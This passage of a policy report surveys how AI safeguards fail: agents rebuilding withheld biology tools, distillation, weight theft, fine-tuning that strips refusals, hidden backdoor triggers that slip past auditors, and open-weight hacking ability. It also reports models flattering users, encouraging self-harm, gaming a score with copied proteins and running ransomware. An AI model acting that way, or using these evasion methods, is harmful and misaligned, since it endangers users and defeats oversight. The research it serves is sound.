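Only the molecular design tool was really unreleased, so its result bears most directly on whether withholding code works. All four agents matched the tool for about the price of a cheap meal. But they were measured on whether their output consisted of chemically valid molecules, which barely distinguishes a good tool from an adequate one. A valid molecule may have no useful biological effect. Muthupandiyan and colleagues do not claim that the agents reproduced the whole tool or improved on it.

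ProteinMPNN was a more demanding test. Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5 per cent with the full paper and 101 per cent with only the abstract. Across all four agents, the full paper raised the average from 84.5 to 92.2 per cent. Publishing only the abstract would therefore have given a developer little protection.

That comparison has a flaw, because ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022 and the agents may have seen its code during training. An automated reviewer found clear or suggestive signs of memorized code in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, but in only three of the 24 attempts at the closed tool, whose code the agents were unlikely to have seen. Memorization might account for some of the success with ProteinMPNN, but it is a less convincing explanation for the success with the closed tool.

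No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol scored around 100 per cent by returning close copies of known proteins instead of building a system that could generate new ones. The best attempt by Claude Opus 5 reached 60 per cent, but almost none of its structures had the folded sheets that are common in natural proteins. The failures don't prove that the task was beyond the agents' skill, because the original developers' training code also scored zero when run for the same 12 hours on the same hardware.

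The study also gave the agents the training data, which a real attacker might lack. If a dangerous tool depends on data that few people hold, restricting access to the data could work where keeping the code secret fails. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest exploring this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is less hopeful about relying on data controls alone. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents may help users restore abilities that developers filtered out or withheld, which could weaken any policy that depends on restricting particular tools or datasets.

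Restrictions on the agents would help only partly. Claude Fable 5 refused to take part in the tests, but Kimi K3 averaged 92 per cent on ProteinMPNN when given the full paper. Kimi K3's weights are open, so no provider could cut off a malicious user who ran it privately. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity specialists used to think of language models as a way to give novices more knowledge, and of biological AI tools as a way to help experts do more advanced work. An agent that can build or modify the expert's tool connects the two risks.

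### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is a different way around access control, because the copier needs only a large supply of the original model's answers and doesn't have to know how the model works. Anthropic reports that it disrupted distillation campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies in 2026, and gives total numbers of exchanges (a request and its answer) for five of them.

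| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. At its peak, it made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The operators wanted Claude's written reasoning as well as its final answers, particularly on software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic says Alibaba used the material to help train three generations of its Qwen models.

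When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used in the campaign, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in these pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so several companies were apparently using the same proxy services. Anthropic has since added classifiers to detect this kind of copying, and Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model.

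Anthropic has an interest in these claims because it is accusing competitors, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much ability they transferred. But Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a copy could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, presumably because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. If that is right, a provider can't keep copies from gaining these abilities by blocking only dangerous questions.

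One case suggests that stronger safeguards can deter copying. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards interfered. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged the protections weaker. The benefit of one provider's safeguards therefore depends partly on how well other providers protect their models.

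Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos, which is not available to the general public. This is to be expected, because distillation means training a copy on a model's answers, and people without access cannot obtain them. The restriction also prevents most legitimate users from using the model.

### Theft of the weights

Access control also depends on keeping the weights secure, because none of these checks apply to a stolen copy. Lotz reports that when Anthropic delayed its next training run to secure its weights, Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Improving security is easier before a valuable model exists than after someone has copied it.

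Outside testing conflicts somewhat with this aim. Hurel and colleagues list the risks of letting evaluators in, including model theft, stolen login details and access that continues after the work has ended. A tester with white-box access may need the files that the developer most wants to protect. Refusing such access would protect the weights but leave outsiders more dependent on what the developer chose to tell them.

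### Disputes over fairness and power

Restricted access tends to favour large, well-known organisations. In June 2026 many major American companies could use Mythos 5 to find security flaws in their systems, while a small software firm or a foreign hospital with equally vulnerable systems might have had no access. Defenders of the policy can answer that large firms and infrastructure providers serve millions of people, who benefit when those organisations repair their software. This is a good argument for admitting them first, but it becomes weaker the longer everyone else has to wait, especially if attackers obtain similar models in the meantime.

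Others object to the government choosing who gets access. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were deciding company by company who could use the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." A government with that discretion could reward political allies or punish companies it dislikes. Leaving the choice to developers would not remove the problem, because a few private companies would then decide who gets a powerful technology. Published criteria, time limits and a right of appeal would constrain both governments and developers, though officials may have to keep some evidence secret.

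A developer can still use a model that it keeps from the public. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. A company that withholds its best model gains an advantage over everyone without access, and checks on customers do not stop a malicious employee from misusing the model.

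Anthropic delayed full internal use of one model, and it plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. It has also given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, what Amodei calls "employee-like access", which may let them notice problems that customers could not. But the company adopted these measures voluntarily, and the 14-day wait is an experiment that it could end.

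## Experiments on removing safeguards by fine-tuning

Checks on customers work only while the provider controls the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train the model further, and a customer of a fine-tuning service can have the provider do it. Researchers have tested how much such training weakens a model's safeguards. They found that refusals are easy to remove, but it is much harder to tell how dangerous the altered model is.

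### Why refusals come off

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The developer then trains it on a far smaller set of examples to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. This later stage changes which answers the model gives but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so someone who removes the refusals by fine-tuning doesn't have to teach the model that knowledge again.

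A model with parameters θ gives each possible answer *a* to a request *u* a probability *p*(*a* | *u*; θ). Refusal training raises the probability of refusing a harmful request. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by Δθ to make the answers in a new set of examples more probable, and nothing in the procedure protects the earlier refusals. If the new examples show compliance, a small Δθ may be enough, because the model can already both refuse and comply. Teaching it a science absent from its earlier training would take a much larger change.

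*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that described fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities. On this view, further training can quickly revive an ability that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. Because it can't revive knowledge the model never had, a stronger defence might be to keep the model from learning dangerous information in the first place.

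### The experiments of 2023

The best-known demonstration of the problem is by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted and let customers train on their own examples, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. They sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies prohibited. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers with the worst grade, before and after fine-tuning.

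| Further training | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with nothing openly harmful in them | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| First set of ordinary, harmless examples | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Second set of ordinary, harmless examples | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

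The starting figures differ because the models ran under different system prompts. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make these models safe. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples undid most of that work and cost less than 20 cents.

The last two rows show fine-tuning without malicious intent, on popular collections of everyday instructions that a business might use to make a model more helpful. Qi and colleagues suggest that the new training may overwrite part of the safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may conflict with learning to refuse. A company that adapts a model into a chatbot for schools could therefore weaken its safeguards without noticing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the research group Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, counts this as an accident risk and lists deliberate tampering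 separately under misuse.

The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo also showed that keeping a model's weights secret was not enough to protect its safeguards. Qi and colleagues had no access to the weights. They uploaded examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and as far as they could tell, the uploads triggered none of its safety checks. They told OpenAI about their results before publishing.

Both models are long obsolete, and the grades measured whether an answer broke the rules, not whether it would help anyone do harm. A model can comply with a request for a weapon design and get the design wrong. The experiments established that refusals were fragile, but provided little evidence of how much a malicious actor would gain by removing them.

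### TamperBench

For several years, researchers tested new defences against tampering with different attacks and different measures, so nobody could compare the results. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences. The models belonged to the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had at most about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

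The test covers nine kinds of tampering. Two are fine-tuning on harmless data, six are fine-tuning meant to cause harm, and one disturbs the model's internal calculations while it runs, without changing its weights. An attacker who fails once can adjust the method and try again, so Hossain and colleagues tried 40 variations for each combination of model and tampering and kept the one that did the most damage.

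They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 on whether they comply with a harmful request and how specific and convincing they are. They also checked that the model was still competent, using MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The reported result is the highest harmfulness score among the variations in which the model kept at least 90% of its MMLU-Pro score from before tampering.

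When Hossain and colleagues dropped the condition on competence and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, one Qwen model with 8 billion parameters fell from 59 to 18 per cent on the knowledge test. Such a model is of little use to an attacker, even though it complies with almost any request.

Even with the condition, all 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The six harmful kinds of fine-tuning had similar effects, with average scores between 0.76 and 0.84, so an attacker would not need to find the best one. Disturbing the internal calculations had a milder effect on the larger models. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened safeguards, as it had in 2023, though much less. One undefended Llama model averaged 0.35 after harmless tampering and 0.85 after malicious tampering.

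In a more limited follow-up, larger models were no safer than smaller ones. Under one kind of harmful fine-tuning, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the smaller version. The follow-up covered only two large models and at most two kinds of tampering, and the largest open-weight models of 2026 are many times larger than those tested.

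The TamperBench score combines a model's willingness to give harmful answers with the quality of those answers, so it is not the probability that an attack would succeed. After tampering, Llama models that Meta had trained to follow instructions refused about as often as the versions without that training, but they scored higher, mostly because their harmful answers were better. The score also rewards convincing answers, which may be wrong. TamperBench gives strong evidence that refusals do not survive tampering, but a developer who wants to know what an attacker could do with a particular model also has to measure that model's abilities.

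### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such an experiment before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that testing only the version a developer releases has a basic flaw, because attackers can change it. They therefore used fine-tuning to try to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and computer hacking. They did not release the resulting models.

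The researchers assumed an attacker who had machine-learning experts, specialist data and more than $1 million worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first fine-tuned the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate almost to zero with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version to do well at biology while searching the web and another on hacking competitions.

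OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two concerns. One was whether an attacker could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls "High", which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. The other was whether the release would give the public new biological abilities. Wallace and colleagues therefore compared the altered model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with competing open-weight models from China.

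| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | Too close to separate |
| Solving problems in laboratory work | Worse | Clearly better |
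| Average of four outside tests by SecureBio | About equal | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |
| Professional-level hacking competitions | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from better web searching. The released model had scored zero on long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After Wallace and colleagues altered the model, it beat the score they used to represent human experts. It still fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that skill.

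Training for hacking achieved very little. The original model had not refused any of the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web searches helped it make progress only 4 per cent of the time. It usually failed for reasons such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or giving up too early. Repeated attempts would have helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated the model would need 367 tries per task to solve three-quarters of the professional-level challenges. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live network would probably attract attention.

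An internal safety group at OpenAI reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. The company released gpt-oss partly because of these results.

The test estimates the upper end of what an attacker could have achieved at the time, because few attackers have OpenAI's training methods or its access to biologists. If OpenAI could not reach the threshold with a serious effort, a small criminal group probably could not either. But a greater effort was possible. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training datasets with no newly discovered flaws in real software, gave the model simple tools, and did not try to restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Most of the tests used harmless substitutes for the steps an attacker would find difficult.

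The estimate also becomes outdated, because anyone can combine the same gpt-oss weights with better training methods, data and supporting software from later years. The failures on simulated networks were those of one model in 2025, and less than a year later a language model ran the JadePuffer ransomware operation by itself.

The comparison with rivals is biased in the other direction, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the Chinese models the same hostile training. They compared the most dangerous version of their own model with ordinary versions of the others, and with equal treatment gpt-oss might have had no lead at all. OpenAI had an interest in finding only a small lead, because it was deciding whether to release the model, although SecureBio's outside tests gave broadly similar results. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on such comparisons, because small increases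 in risk accumulate.

Few other developers seem to have run a test like this. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. The developers of six families mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, but only the developer of gpt-oss reported any tests of tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

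That statement is probably too old to rely on. It was published in 2026 but relies on a survey of models released up to October 2025, and developers can run tests they never publish. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains how the American company assessed its open-weight model Inkling and commits it to "robust safety testing" of the models it releases, so gpt-oss may no longer be the only case.

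### Filtering the training data

If refusals are easy to remove and leave dangerous knowledge behind, a developer can try to keep the model from learning that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on an unfiltered collection of text and others on versions without documents on dual-use biology.

The filter first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. More than 90 per cent of documents passed at this stage, which limited the computing required. In one version, a small language model then reviewed some of the flagged documents to keep harmless ones. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4 per cent of those used in pretraining. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train a model.

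To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. In the original set, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with an expected 25 per cent for blind guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of general knowledge.

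The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models whose defences were added after pretraining. They remained substantially resistant through 10,000 training steps (small adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. Harmless fine-tuning quickly weakened the other defences but did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

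These numbers are a smaller obstacle than they seem. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred fine-tuning steps can probably run thousands, and their longest attacks took less than a day on two graphics processors. They think good training text may be harder to obtain than computing power. The harmless dataset they used in their attacks came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and a dangerous one would require rarer expertise. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether a shortage of such data would hold attackers back.

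A simpler way around filtering is to give the model the missing information when it needs it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dual-use biology and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. A model that can search the web could find many such passages itself.

This weakness is less serious than it first appears, because an attacker who can find the right passage can also read it. A capable model might still help the attacker understand the passage and apply it to a practical problem. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model that can look up a subject it was not trained on performs as well on complex real tasks as one that learned the subject in training. The filtered model may well remain at a disadvantage, since human experts search their own field better than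 outsiders do.

The weakness could be useful in a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a restricted library of dual-use biology only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then get full answers, while an attacker who got past the model's refusals would get less dual-use information.

The results for gpt-oss were much less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material from the model's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After they removed refusals from both, the two performed about equally well on biology, so the reduction had no clear effect.

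The two results do not necessarily conflict. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly every document that touched on their subject, whereas a model can still learn plenty from half a collection, especially if it is much larger. The comparison with o4-mini was also rough, since the two models may have differed in other ways that affected their performance on biology. Casper and colleagues conclude that the success of filtering may depend on how it is done, and few developers publish those details.

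According to O'Brien and colleagues, filtering training data works best against precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. Researchers who filtered out toxic language had much less success, because a model can be abusive without knowing rare facts. By the same reasoning, filtering would do little against fraud, where the attacker mainly needs fluent and persuasive writing. In computer security, filtering could also weaken defense, because a model that has learned nothing about how attacks work would be poor at stopping them.

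Larger models raise a further doubt, because they may work out dangerous conclusions from harmless material. Anthropic found that copies of its models could gain hazardous abilities from exchanges that hardly mentioned hazardous subjects, which supports this concern. O'Brien and colleagues used small models and multiple-choice questions, so their experiment cannot show how well the method would work on the strongest systems.

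O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about dangerous biology, hoping this would interfere with later attempts to teach them the truth. It gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and in many cases the models did better on the dangerous questions afterwards. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

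### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Most developers already have a trained model and would prefer not to start again. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from such a model. One of the best known, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful subjects scramble its internal processing. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking stopped models from using a supplied passage that contained the answer, which filtering did not. Combining the two methods protected against several attacks better than either did alone, but no combination held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

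In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model so that later attempts to fine-tune it for harm make little progress. This is difficult because the developer has to choose which attacks to simulate, and a real attacker can use others.

According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences against hostile fine-tuning often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples or steps. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency.

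In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models and likewise concluded that none reliably withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. For example, two defences cut the Llama models' competence scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, but harmfulness after malicious tampering still averaged at least 0.70.

A method called TAR did slightly better. Its released version lowered the worst-case harmfulness score of a Llama model by 0.12. But the defended model's competence score was only 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended original. Part of the gap came from the defended model not following the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers. Few people would choose a model this much less competent when they can download the original for free.

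How effective a defence looks depends heavily on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weak attack, and it cut the harmfulness score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was at least 0.82 with every version of the defences in that experiment.

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make tampering expensive. Concordia AI and Z.AI note in their framework that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models already takes substantial computing and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But only one of them has to succeed and share the altered model for others to use it. If tampering cost $50,000, for example, and a thousand people used the result, the cost would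 be $50 per user. A defence therefore has to deter the most capable attacker who is willing to publish the result, not just the average one.

### Screening fine-tuning jobs

A company that offers fine-tuning on its own computers can reject harmful examples before training begins. In 2023 Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful requests through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged 17 of them. GPT-4, acting as a judge, flagged all 100. Neither flagged a set of ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful, though fine-tuning on it had removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

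Better screening has not stopped attackers from misusing fine-tuning. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found that attackers could still use harmless-looking data to introduce harmful behaviour, and got past the detection systems on OpenAI's service. Their argument applies to any screen that judges examples one by one, because individually harmless examples can have a harmful combined effect.

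The provider can also add its own safety examples to every customer's training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these with 100 harmful examples, the share of answers with the worst grade fell from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent, still well above the 1.8 per cent measured before any fine-tuning. With ordinary harmless data, the same method reduced the share from 31.8 to about 20 per cent.

Another approach is to examine the model after training. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) proposes an AI auditor that can read the customer's data, query the model before and after fine-tuning, and rate the risk of the fine-tuning job. The auditor can flag a job even when the data looks harmless, because it can detect that the model now answers requests it used to refuse.

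Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that looked almost safe under ordinary testing, where 4.2 per cent of its answers received the worst grade for harmfulness. When requests contained a hidden trigger, the figure rose to 63.3 per cent. An auditor who did not know the trigger would probably have approved the model.

Strict auditing would also affect many innocent customers, since harmless fine-tuning weakens safeguards too. If a provider treated every loss of refusals as a sign of malice, it would mostly accuse businesses with ordinary data, just as screening users mostly flags innocent ones. The provider would do better to repair the model or decline to run it, without assuming anything about the customer's intent.

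## The spread of open-weight models and the dispute over releasing them

A provider can refuse to run a customer's fine-tuned model if it distrusts it, but nobody can block a model that people have already downloaded. The dispute over open weights is therefore mostly about whether to publish them. It intensified in August 2026, when the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model had become so good at hacking.

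### Downloads and altered copies

Many developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Casper and colleagues put OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million downloads a month. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads on 6 September 2026, nine days after Z.ai released the weights. By then other people had posted 37 compressed versions of the model, which need less memory, and three fine-tuned ones.

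Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use a model. One company can add thousands of downloads if its servers fetch the files every time they restart, while a hosting company can download a model once and serve a million customers. The counts also omit copies that people share privately.

Download counts also don't show why people downloaded a model. If one in 100,000 GLM-5.3 downloads had gone to someone planning an attack, that would be about four people, too few to noticeably change the total.

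Altered versions are somewhat more informative, because somebody had to make them. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and they cite research that found some were built for malicious tasks. Removing refusals doesn't prove bad intent, since a security tester or a crime novelist may also want a model that doesn't refuse. The number of versions also doesn't show how many people use each one.

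There is direct evidence of harm from open-weight image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered versions of these models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Their sources include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material. Hosting sites ban harmful models but struggle to find them among the many they host, partly because testing each one takes computing power.

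### How far open models lag behind closed ones

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technical non-expert to expert level. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

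AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got roughly as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The network had no active defenders, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-guarded company. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

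How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the ability being measured. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's hacking ability matched that of a closed model from four months earlier, but its overall ability matched that of one from six months earlier.

AISI warned that it could not predict from its July result whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. GLM-5.3, an open model, came out in August. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that the model was strong at building complete software attacks without human help, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

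The open-weight model GLM-5.3 has not caught up with the best closed models at carrying out cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. It completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best recorded result for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 performs at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, as measured by an index the research group Epoch AI compiles from several hacking tests.

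Z.ai's own scores show where the remaining gap lies. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known security flaws, and the other two measure how well it can turn flaws into working attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 (closed) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
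| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in six hours | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 is as good as the two closed models at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. A developer's tests of its own product deserve some caution, though CAISI also measured Kimi K3 at 32 per cent on ExploitBench.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a similar model. But a hospital that replaces its software every few years can't do much during a lag of four to seven months.

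### Why nobody can undo a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss. Even if Hugging Face deleted the download page, existing copies would keep working and their owners could share them. A developer can publish a repaired version, but a malicious user has reason to keep the old one.

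A downloaded model sends no data back to its developer, so the developer also can't see how people use it, notice a pattern of abuse, or trace that abuse to a person.

Developers can hide identifying marks in the weights, and researchers can sometimes work out which model an altered copy descends from. Both methods help only after somebody has found the copy, and a skilled user can often defeat them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, suggests looking for indirect signs, such as abuse of similar hosted models and dangerous variants posted publicly. A careful attacker who keeps a copy private would leave neither of these signs.

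### How one altered copy serves many people

Concordia AI and Z.ai sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers.

| Tier | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software and try published ways around its refusals, without changing the weights |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on a single server with public tools |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build agents and other software around it |
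| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to the original developer's |

Few people belong to the upper tiers, but ordinary users can get an altered copy of a model once a single team posts one. Suppose 200 teams could remove a model's safeguards, and each had a 2 per cent chance of publishing the altered copy. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would publish it would be about 98 per cent.

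Running the altered copy still takes far more memory than the 16 or 32 gigabytes in a typical laptop. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which would take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German AI site, gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware barrier brutal. That minimum is little more than two bits per parameter, so it assumes heavy compression, which usually makes a model less capable.

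People without the hardware can pay a company to run the model for them. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run on its simulated network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, compared with $85 for the closed Claude models they roughly matched. But a legitimate host can screen requests and ban customers, so an attacker who uses one gives up the privacy that makes open weights attractive. Someone who wants to avoid all supervision has to buy or rent the processors, or find a host that doesn't care what its customers do.

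Smaller models are a cheaper way to avoid supervision. Gomes points out that free programs already run compressed models on home computers, and that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware requirements therefore limit who can run the newest and largest models, but they probably won't keep any given level of ability out of reach for long.

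### The marginal-risk argument

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues gave the case for judging open models by their marginal risk in their 2024 paper on the societal impact of such models. As an argument against restricting a particular release, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A release is to blame only for harm that would not have happened without it.
2. Malicious actors already have the internet, hosted models, earlier open models and ordinary software.
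3. For the threat in question, these tools already provide most of what the new model would, or existing defences would stop the rest.
4. The release therefore adds little risk from that threat.
5. Open release has large benefits, and preventing a little harm does not justify losing them.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, which has to be checked separately for each threat. It is false for synthetic child abuse images, and the results for GLM-5.3 make it much harder to defend for hacking than it was in 2024.

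The premise also leaves room for a comparison that understates the risk of a release. A new model should be compared with the help that attackers can actually get from existing models. GLM-5.3 is weaker than Fable 5, but Anthropic's safeguards keep malicious actors from using all of Fable 5's ability. Fasano and colleagues found that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and never got past those of the protected Claude models they tested. A weaker model with flimsy safeguards may therefore add a lot to the help available to attackers.

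Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor that has accused Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, of copying its models. Their finding is still believable, because the fine-tuning experiments had already shown that refusals are easy to remove.

Hacking scores also illustrate the objection that small additions to risk accumulate. On ExploitBench, the best open score in Z.ai's table rose from 24 per cent with GLM-5.2 in June to 32 per cent with Kimi K3, and then to 54 per cent with GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot AI could say that Kimi K3 added only 8 points to what was already available, and Z.ai could then report a 22-point increase over Kimi K3, but neither figure would show the full 30-point gain since June. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as the latest increase.

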